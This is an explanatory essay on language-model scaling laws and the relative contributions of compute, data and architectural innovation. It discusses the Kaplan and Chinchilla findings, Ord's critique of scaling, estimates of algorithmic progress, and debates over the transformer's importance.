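*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the first recommendation looks odd given the 2020 paper's own exponents, which had loss falling slightly faster with more data than with more parameters. The recommendation was based on large models learning more from each token, so on a fixed budget it seemed best to build a very large model and stop training it early. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3 and DeepMind's larger Gopher on about 300 billion tokens each.

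DeepMind then used as much compute as it had for Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on over four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Applying the corrected formula to both models shows that too much of Gopher's compute went to model size and too little to training text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited training | Removable loss |
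|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.157 |

DeepMind's researchers made a reasonable guess about why the 2020 study got this wrong, but the guess seems to have been mostly mistaken. They blamed the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run, but the 2020 study used one long schedule for every run, so the short runs ended before the rate had come down.

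*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the old result and then corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The exponent describing how fast the best model size grows with compute started at about 0.84 on the main dataset, near the 2020 paper's raw value before adjustments. Counting the compute in the network's last layer lowered it to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an initial phase with a low learning rate that had taken up most of the small models' training, lowered it to 0.60. Changing the learning-rate schedule, DeepMind's explanation for the discrepancy, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other settings separately for each model size, without lowering the learning rate during training, gave 0.50, matching DeepMind's result. Pearce and Song attributed more of the discrepancy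 to how parameters were counted, but they also found that the schedule made little difference.

The fixes lowered the loss of small models much more than that of large ones. Poorly tuned small models therefore exaggerate the benefit of scale, which can distort any comparison of methods across model sizes. The dispute also shows that a smooth scaling curve can be misleading, since the leading laboratories followed a well-measured law for about two years and wasted part of their compute. Correcting the law made training more efficient, so the resulting gain should be counted among improvements in method.

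### Five hundred times the compute for half the errors

Loss is a cleaner measure than benchmark scores. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) examined how compute relates to those scores and produced alarming estimates.

They first used theory to estimate the best case. Statistical error typically shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. Deep networks work best with more parameters than examples, so the network has to grow fourfold too. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows sixteenfold, the fourth power of the improvement.

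"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" reviews 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text. Many of them didn't report their compute. For ImageNet, which had the best data, it compares the error rates of published models with the number of operations each network performs in a single pass, and finds that compute grew as the ninth power of performance. Halving the error therefore takes 2⁹, or 512, times as much compute. A 2021 IEEE Spectrum article by the same researchers gives the figure as "more than 500 times". The 95% confidence interval on the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, so the multiple could be anywhere from 128 to about 15,000. Compute explained 43% of the variation between models.

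They then extrapolated to lower error rates using both a power law and an exponential, because the two fitted the existing data about equally well.

| Benchmark | Best error rate at the time | Target | Training cost, power law | Training cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (classifying images) | 11.5% | 5% | $10¹¹ | $10¹⁹ |
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 1% | $10²⁰ | $10¹¹² |
| MS COCO (finding objects in images) | 46.7% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10²¹ |
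| SQuAD 1.1 (answering questions on a text) | 4.6% | 2% | $10⁷ | $10¹⁵ |

Two equally good fits differ by a factor of a hundred million at the first ImageNet target, so the data only weakly constrain the cost of reaching it. Even the lower ImageNet projection is steeper than the headline ninth-power relation. Under that relation, cutting error from 11.5% to 5% takes about 1,800 times the compute, while the projection assumes about 100,000 times. The larger multiple matches a second estimate in the paper, which measured compute by the hardware used and gave an exponent near 14. With the ninth power, the same target would have cost around $2 billion instead of $100 billion.

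Thompson and colleagues presented these sums as a measure of how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and didn't expect anyone to pay them. They concluded that deep learning would soon stagnate unless researchers found cheaper methods.

On ImageNet itself, the forecast has held up in a narrow sense. Google's CoCa model reached an error of 9.0% in 2022, and nobody spent $100 billion to get to 5%, but by then there was little reason to try. Some ImageNet pictures are mislabeled or could reasonably have several labels, so part of the remaining error is a floor like the one under the loss. A curve without a floor estimates the cost of removing that error as if more compute could do it.

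The broader forecast of stagnation failed partly because methods became more efficient, which the paper had allowed for. In the paper's own data, three years of better algorithms were worth about as much as ten times the compute. The paper didn't allow for one training run improving many benchmarks, and its projections assume a separate run for each. A large language model is pretrained once and can then answer questions, translate and pick out names, so a run too large to justify for one score may be worthwhile if it improves hundreds.

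The comparison between published models also doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because later models differ from earlier ones in design and data too. Adding a time trend to a regression only roughly separates these effects.

### Is scaling a bad bargain?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord makes a general case against being impressed by the gains from scaling. He starts with a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model, which shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a straight line as compute grows. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step in accuracy takes an exponentially growing amount of compute. In computer science, this is usually a sign that a method amounts to brute force.

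He finds the same pattern in the scaling laws. If we define accuracy as one divided by the loss, the 2020 exponents mean that compute has to grow as the twentieth power of accuracy, data as the eleventh and parameters as the thirteenth. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute. He argues that in most fields, people would think things were going badly if a noticeable improvement took 70 times the resources. He cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, but the compute needed still rises just as steeply with accuracy.

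In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord said the industry had halved the error once by using a million times the compute. He said a second halving would take another millionfold increase, and a third was probably out of reach.

Ord's arithmetic is right for the 2020 formula, but whether a millionfold increase in compute brings a poor return depends on how valuable it is to halve the loss, which the formula doesn't measure. In his example, the loss falls from 6 to 3, which raises the typical probability given to the correct token from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. Accuracy therefore doubles if it is defined as the inverse of the loss, and rises twentyfold if it is defined as that probability. Both definitions are reasonable. Ord also cites the bend in DeepMind's curve as evidence that scaling is even worse than the 2020 law suggested. That is fair if the goal is to reduce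 total loss, but a curve approaching a floor has to bend this way, even for a method that is steadily eliminating avoidable errors.

Comparing Gopher and Chinchilla gives some idea of how much a small change in loss can matter. Under the corrected formula, their losses differ by 0.026, about 1.3% of the total. On the MMLU exam, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. The two models differed in a few other details of training, and training on more text may help with exam questions in particular, so this comparison can't be used to convert loss into ability in general. But it is evidence against assuming that a 1% change in loss means a 1% change in the abilities people care about.

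Ord thinks scaling enthusiasts were right that there was room to raise spending many thousandfold, and that the payoff might justify it, since a system's financial value could rise much faster than its technical quality. But he denies that the scaling laws were good news about efficiency, calling them evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He also takes the human mind's ability to learn from far less text as a sign that someone may one day find a method with much better returns.

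This makes the original inference weak. A slowly falling loss implies slowing progress only if compute stops growing exponentially and if ability and usefulness improve in simple proportion to the fall in loss. The first condition could become true at any time, since companies can run short of money, chips, electricity or text. The best reply to Ord denies the second.

### Small errors and long tasks

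Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests hide the value of the last few points of accuracy. Consider a task that takes many steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. The length *H* that it completes half the time is the one for which *p*^*H* equals one half, so

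*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

At 99% accuracy per step, this is 0.693 divided by 0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9% it is about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 10,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 100 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 steps |

Improving a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% on a benchmark of single steps would add less than one point and look like saturation. But the model would make a tenth as many errors, so it could finish jobs about ten times as long at the same success rate. A steady doubling of task length, such as the organisation METR has reported for software tasks, is therefore compatible with ever smaller gains in accuracy per step.

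This is a good answer to anyone who takes a flattening score to mean that ability is flattening. It's a weaker answer to Ord, because doubling the task length requires halving the error rate, and the formula doesn't give the compute needed to do that. Suppose the error per step fell at the same rate as the removable loss in the Chinchilla formula. Ten times the compute would then let a model complete tasks about 1.5 times as long, and doubling the length would take about 50 times the compute. Nobody has shown that step errors follow this law, but the example shows that the last few points of accuracy can be valuable because of compounding and still take a lot of compute to gain.

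The formula also assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, regardless of earlier steps, and that a model never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task designed to need no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time.

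Even the best model in this experiment, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 99% per step would have kept it at or above 50% until turn 69, so its accuracy per step must have dropped.

Part of the reason was the growing length of the conversation. To look for another, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of its totals were wrong. The more errors a model saw in its own earlier answers, the more new ones it made. Scale solved only the length problem. Models of over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they got worse as the researchers added mistakes. Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before each answer weren't affected by earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

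Errors are therefore not independent for models that answer directly, and the simple formula overstates how far such models will get. In a summary for *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, however, Ord describes a model in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. He says that this model can explain how success declines as tasks get longer. The two results concern different systems and tasks, so both may be right.

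Larger models kept adding correctly for longer, although they knew nothing useful that the smaller ones didn't, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking with size. Taking a majority vote over several answers from one model didn't produce the same gain. This is good evidence that larger models are more reliable in ways that short tests don't detect. But the researchers tested at most four sizes per model family, too few to fit a scaling law. The task is also simple enough for a pocket calculator to do perfectly, and the scoring gives no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake, which matters a great deal in ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on the task is necessary for long real-world tasks but far from sufficient.

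### Did larger pretraining runs stop paying?

Until late 2024, the debate over diminishing returns was mainly about how to describe a trend that most people expected to continue. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a longtime strong believer in scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. A month later he told a conference that pretraining as we know it would end, because compute was growing but the supply of text was not.

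In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far. By the company's figures, it scored 71% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 54% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a far cheaper model that reasons before it answers, scored 80%. Many people took this as proof that more pretraining would bring little further improvement.

The smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was what the Chinchilla scaling law predicted. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's, while the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been about seventyfold. Under the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase removes a third of the reducible loss, and a seventyfold increase removes a little over half. Showing that returns had become worse than expected would require the loss OpenAI forecast for the run and the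 loss it got, and the newspaper reports contained neither. The case against GPT-4.5 was that, for many tasks, OpenAI got more for the same money by spending it on later training and longer reasoning.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was clearly the better model. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found a quicker return in post-training a smaller model, and it expected the next generation to use more compute again. If the estimate is right, the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 can't have come from a larger training run, though this doesn't show that a larger run would have failed to improve the model.

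Ord (2025) wrote in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the scaling of pretraining compute had stalled. Because he also thought that reinforcement learning (RL) gives poor returns, he expected less progress from compute overall, and more of the remaining progress to come from spending longer on each answer. Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, though he expected it to make a difference.

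Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, has argued that the link between compute and performance is breaking down. Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which outperforms both BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, and Falcon 180B. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while BLOOM was trained on fewer than 400 billion. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B used nearly twice as much training compute as BLOOM, so the comparison mostly repeats Chinchilla's finding that a smaller model trained on more data can outperform a larger one. Falcon 180B is better evidence for her argument, because it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and used about five times as much compute as Llama-3 8B.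 Hooker's claim that scaling laws predict pretraining loss much more reliably than performance on tasks is better supported.

Google made the opposite claim when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the project who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, wrote that pretraining had produced a gain over the previous version as large as any the team had seen, and that no limit was in sight. He had an interest in saying so. He credited better pretraining in general, which could mean better data or design as easily as more compute, and Google didn't publish the figures needed to separate them.

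The best systematic evidence from 2026 comes from outside the large companies. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues gathered scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a boundary, a score near the top of what models with that much compute achieve after any later training. They fitted this boundary to older models and checked whether newer ones stayed within it.

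They did on four of the six benchmarks, to within two percentage points of the expected share. So on those tests, several years of better training recipes had barely raised the best score available at a given amount of pretraining compute, and developers generally needed a larger training run to score higher. This gives some support to the view that more pretraining compute still raises scores, but the support is limited because the fitted curve can only rise or level off as compute grows, so it could not have shown a decline. The study's worked example, a budget of 10²⁴ operations, is also only about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4 and provides little evidence about much larger runs.

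In mathematics, by contrast, the boundary kept moving upwards, and newer models scored higher than older ones with the same pretraining compute. Something other than larger pretraining runs produced those gains.

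## How much came from new architectures

The critics also claimed that few of the gains since about 2018 came from new ideas. A better design and a larger training run can lower the loss by the same amount, so researchers test this claim by measuring both in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

### A common unit for ideas and compute

Suppose an older design needs 10²⁰ training operations to reach a certain loss, and a newer one needs only 2 × 10¹⁹. The newer design has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, because the older one needs five times the compute to match it. If a second improvement has a gain of 3 and the two don't interfere, their combined gain is 15. Because gains multiply, researchers compare their logarithms to work out each improvement's share of the total.

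The gain from a new method can depend on how much compute the models use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function *f*, such that the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with compute *C*. If *f* is the same at every scale, an experiment on small models is enough to measure it. If *f* grows with *C*, small experiments will understate the gain for large models, and a figure from the largest models will overstate it for anyone with a small compute budget.

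Some useful inventions show almost no gain in this unit. FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation so that a chip moves less data in and out of its slow memory. The number of operations stays about the same, so its gain is about 1. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding it to a model of about 110 million parameters cut training time from 484 minutes to 320.

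### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of total progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and could use 231. For each of these, they had the publication date, parameter count, amount of training text, and loss on one of three standard text collections. The models' training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude.

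They then took the Chinchilla formula and made each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

*L* = *A*/(*N*e^(*at*))^α + *B*/(*D*e^(*bt*))^β,

where *t* is the publication date in years from a fixed starting point. Their preferred version has no floor. The fit chooses the rates *a* and *b* that best explain why later models have a lower loss than their size and training text would predict. Compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the compute needed for a given loss shrinks at the rate *a* + *b*. On this estimate it halved about every eight months. The uncertainty is large, and it grew when the team revised the paper. The preprint gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, while the version presented at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22.

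If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 7.5 months, the median estimate across the conference version's models, efficiency grows about 22,000-fold in nine years. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and they found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also warn that the gain may depend on scale, so a tiny modern model would not necessarily match an old model thousands of times its size.

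Even with this generous figure for ideas, compute contributed more, because the amount used in training grew about a millionfold over the same nine years. Averaging each factor's contribution over the possible orders of adding them, the team credited 60–95% of the improvement to more compute and data and 5–40% to better algorithms. For the step from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3, the conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 7% of the improvement to efficiency and the rest to more parameters and text. These are rough point estimates, but they are consistent with critics' description of GPT-3 as a larger GPT-2.

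### What share belongs to the transformer?

People cite this paper for three different figures on the transformer's gain. The team estimated the gain with a formula that multiplies every transformer's loss by a constant factor.

| Version | Reduction in loss | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of total gain (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, March 2024 | 4.6% | 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) | 20% |
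| Conference version | 5.4% | 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) | 23% |

Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho and colleagues with a third figure, a gain of 60. This probably comes from a gain of 61 that Ho and colleagues mention from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. That study compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 network on English-to-French translation. Ho and colleagues' own current estimate is 9.6.

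Loss falls so slowly with compute that a 5% reduction can be worth nearly ten times the compute. This conversion depends heavily on the fitted exponent. With the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling law, a 5.4% reduction would be worth only about three times the compute. The method also assumes that the transformer lowers loss by the same percentage at every scale. The transformer's estimated gain therefore barely changes with scale, from a factor of 8.4 at 10²² operations to 9.6 at 10²⁵, and the fit was unlikely to detect an advantage that grows.

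*Algorithmic progress in language models*, Epoch AI's summary of a preprint it led, estimates that the transformer was worth almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, and the Chinchilla correction between 8 and 16 months.

### Laboratories choose their own compute

These estimates rely on records of models that laboratories chose to build, knowing a good deal about their own methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the estimates. A laboratory whose unusually good methods let it beat its rivals with less data may stop there. If it does, the records will contain good small models alongside mediocre large ones, and the fit will attribute too little progress to data and too much to the passage of time. If the best-equipped laboratories have both the best methods and the most data, the fit will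 instead attribute too little progress to methods.

In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when the correlation between data and the hidden quality of methods was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. He warns that the exact figures depend on his assumptions.

To guess which case applies, Whitfill compared the exponent on data from controlled experiments, about 0.37, with the one in Ho and colleagues' fit, about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so as a first pass he suggests that the rate may be nine times too high. Because gains compound, dividing the rate by nine would reduce a 22,000-fold gain over nine years to its ninth root, or about 3-fold.

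That seems too drastic. The 0.37 comes from a formula with a floor and the 0.04 from one without, and leaving out the floor makes an exponent look much smaller. It should also shrink the coefficient on time by a similar proportion, so the ratio stays roughly the same. Ho and colleagues checked that adding a floor made little difference to their halving time. Whitfill lists selection as only one of many possible reasons for the gap between the exponents. His general point still applies to nearly every estimate made from published models. Researchers can avoid the problem by setting the method and the compute themselves.

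### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested the components of a modern transformer in a November 2025 paper, which they later revised. They started with a model of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function, which shapes the output of each unit (SwiGLU for GeLU) | 1.17 |
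| Newer way of marking each token's position (rotary for sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |
| Newer rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW for SGD) | 1.67 |

The gains are small, and they shrink further when the changes are combined. The researchers built a "Retro" transformer with four components from around 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the move from an LSTM to the modern transformer, the same method predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

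Their explanation is that the parts of a design are suited to each other. If someone puts a Model T engine into a modern car, the car may run worse than a Model T did, which exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed. The exact size of the mismatch is uncertain. When the team compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the 1.33 rose to 2.7 and the 7.9 fell to 5.9.

Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the team took rough figures from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these together, and then by 7.9, gives about 76. The estimate from published models was nearly 300 times as large.

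### A gap that widens with compute

One possible explanation is that the gain depends on scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

The removable loss fell with compute *C* as *C*^(−0.093) for the modern transformer and *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM. The ratio of these exponents is about 1.39, so if the transformer gets ten times the compute, the LSTM needs 10^1.39, or about 24, times its previous compute to match it. The LSTM's compute disadvantage therefore grows by a factor of 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

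The measured gap between the LSTM and the transformer widens as loss falls. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. At 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, even an old-style transformer trained according to Kaplan's advice comes out 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.

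The Retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. So the newer components gave a roughly constant benefit, while the benefit of switching from the LSTM grew with scale. The team also calculated that moving from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's gained developers a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. This gain also grows at large scale, because Kaplan's advice becomes more wasteful. The calculation uses DeepMind's original constants, which later work corrected.

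These factors multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer's factor of 352 accounts for 72% of the total (ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 5.86/8.12).

| Source of the gain, at 2023 compute | Factor | Share of total (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and newer components | 2.6 | 12% |

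The first two rows together make up 88%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The real gap may be larger, because Ho and colleagues count their 22,000 from 2014, while Gundlach and colleagues compare it with their own total for 2012 to 2023. Halving every eight months for those eleven years would give about 90,000.

This decomposition is good evidence for the critics of 2020 to 2022. The last two rows cover the gains the team counted after the first transformers, and they multiply to about 10. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1 times a year, or nearly 5,000 times from 2017 to 2023. If the figures are roughly right, new ideas in pretraining contributed far less than compute did. But the count leaves out better training text, all post-training, and the engineering that made such large runs possible.

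### Progress compared with what?

A widening gap also makes the phrase "rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, changing only the scale, with about four times as much compute as the year before. Compared with a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, its models have a constant gain of 2, so its methods improve by 0% a year. Compared with an LSTM, the same models' gain grows by about 63% a year.

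Both figures are correct. The second measures how far a developer who had stayed with LSTMs would be falling behind. A forecaster who mistook it for the rate of new ideas would expect methods to keep improving even if compute stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the steady progress in earlier estimates may come from a few old inventions becoming more advantageous as compute grew steadily.

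At 10¹⁶ operations, better methods over the whole period may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years. A university group with a few chips has thus gained much less from the new methods than a large laboratory.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight older chips. The largest used very roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves to about 100,000 times more computation.

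Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over such a wide range of compute. When the team kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed and made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The upper end is higher than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Most of the gain still depended on scale under these changes, so that conclusion is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

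The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, and a few poor settings can greatly distort a scaling curve, as happened with Kaplan's law. Gundlach and colleagues did tune the learning rate separately for each design, and they checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their single-layer one. But, following earlier practice, they passed the error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time in the LSTM, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens of each text. On the other hand, the short texts could have hurt the transformer, whose advantage tends to grow with more context.

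The largest gap in the evidence is on training text. The team ran no experiments on it because losses measured on different collections of text are hard to compare. In one large comparison, most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other, but the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection. The revised paper cites a September 2026 essay by Patel and Han titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If that is true of recent years, counting architectures misses most of what changed.

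### Small improvements, tested again

Sanderson and colleagues also estimated the gains from individual inventions, first using results in the original papers. They put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50, based on the translation results in Google's 2017 paper introducing it. The upper figure comes from comparing one transformer with an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose answers are combined. An ensemble multiplies the compute for a modest improvement, so 50 is probably too high as a comparison between designs. That comparison was also with convolutional networks, not LSTMs.

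In their own experiments, the researchers trained models of about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They expected some changes to help at every scale and others only in large models.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
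| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks at fewer tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two rows fit the prediction, since both changes hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. The first three fit less well, because their gains were supposed to be independent of scale, yet the combined gain fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and counting steps to a target loss is a crude measure. At 110 million parameters, for example, rotary encoding ended with a much lower loss than layer normalisation, but its measured gain was smaller.

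In 2021, Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the transformer in the same way in one shared codebase. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* found that most made no meaningful difference. The changes that helped were mostly minor, such as newer activation functions and simpler normalisation, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. Some of the other successful changes used more parameters or more compute. A published gain may therefore depend on details of the original set-up, and multiplying the gains from many papers will give a total that is much too high.

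### Newer designs

Mixture-of-experts is the most widely used change since then. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. This lets a model have far more parameters without doing more calculation per token.

Estimates of the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts models range from less than 2-fold to 11-fold. Sanderson and colleagues got the highest estimate by comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million and did no better. But the two models also differed in their training text, chips and many other details. Sanderson and colleagues consider a 7-fold gain more reliable, which comes from Google's comparison of a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one that used the same compute per token. They also cite a comparison in which DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter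 model matched a dense 7-billion-parameter one with 40% of the compute, a 2.5-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed several comparisons and settled on a gain of 2-fold at most.

Choosing 7 instead of 2 would raise their total from 3,360 to about 11,800 and lower the transformer's share from 72% to 63%. This would weaken the claim that little happened after 2017, but the transformer would still have contributed more than everything else combined. Since 2023, developers have also found better ways to increase the number of experts, and the gain from these methods may grow with scale.

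Other recent designs change attention itself. Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so twice as much text takes four times as many comparisons. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a running memory of fixed size, as an LSTM does, but chips can still process the text in parallel during training. Hybrids combine a few layers of full attention with many linear ones. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that its hybrid, Kimi Linear, had a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.16 over full attention. The larger benefit was speed, as it generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. That same month MiniMax, another Chinese developer, returned to full attention for its M2 model. It reported that hybrids had looked as good as full attention in small tests but did worse at multi-step reasoning when it made them larger.

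These are the companies' own results, and neither suggests another change as large as the transformer. MiniMax's experience also shows that when a design's gains depend on scale, a laboratory can't find out how well it works in a large model without paying to train one.

### A different result in vision

The transformer's advantage over older designs is much less clear for images. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture for local patterns, led the field until transformers overtook them around 2020. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Liu and colleagues gave a standard convolutional network the training recipe and several design details of vision transformers. The modified network matched or beat comparable transformers. A year later, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images. After fine-tuning, these networks did about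 as well on ImageNet as vision transformers with similar compute budgets.

Part of the apparent benefit of attention thus came from better training, which can produce large gains on its own. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy took a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its errors by 60% by applying modern training methods, without changing the network's size.

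This makes the missing work on LSTMs more worrying. But convolutional networks, like transformers, let chips process all parts of an image at once. An ordinary LSTM has to read a text in order, and no change to the training recipe removes that limit.

### Would scaling have stalled without the transformer?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Gwern Branwen argued about the transformer's importance in a 2021 online discussion of whether AI would improve smoothly or make a sudden leap. They were looking at a graph from Kaplan and colleagues that showed LSTMs falling behind transformers as the models grew towards 100 million parameters.

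Christiano accepted that transformers were a big deal but thought they were a poor example of a sudden leap, because the LSTMs on the graph faltered at a tiny scale compared with what the field later used. In his view, a real leap would require that researchers were working with perhaps 10³⁰ operations, that their methods had stopped benefiting at 10²⁵, and that they then found a method more than ten times better. He expected this to become less likely as a field grows, because more people and money go into finding each improvement. Another participant in the debate noted that scores on Penn Treebank, one of the text collections Ho and colleagues later used, had improved at roughly the same rate before and after the first transformers.

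Gwern wrote that recurrent networks such as the LSTM were not "a tweak or two away" from transformers and could not make good use of more compute. Without the transformer, he argued, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3, seen little improvement and given up, and the field would have carried on with models of under 100 million parameters. He thought people could observe the difference between the architectures directly, because nobody had produced a recurrent network that scaled as well as a transformer.

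Christiano replied that nobody can observe what other researchers would have done. Attention was already a popular addition to LSTMs before 2017, so Gwern had to specify whether, in his alternative history, nobody had invented attention or everyone had used it without thinking of building a network mainly out of it. Christiano said he might agree with Gwern about the consequences in some versions, but he was less interested in a version he considered implausible than in what had actually happened. A third participant remembered Gwern expecting most differences between designs to vanish at large scale, with recurrent and convolutional networks still performing well after minor changes.

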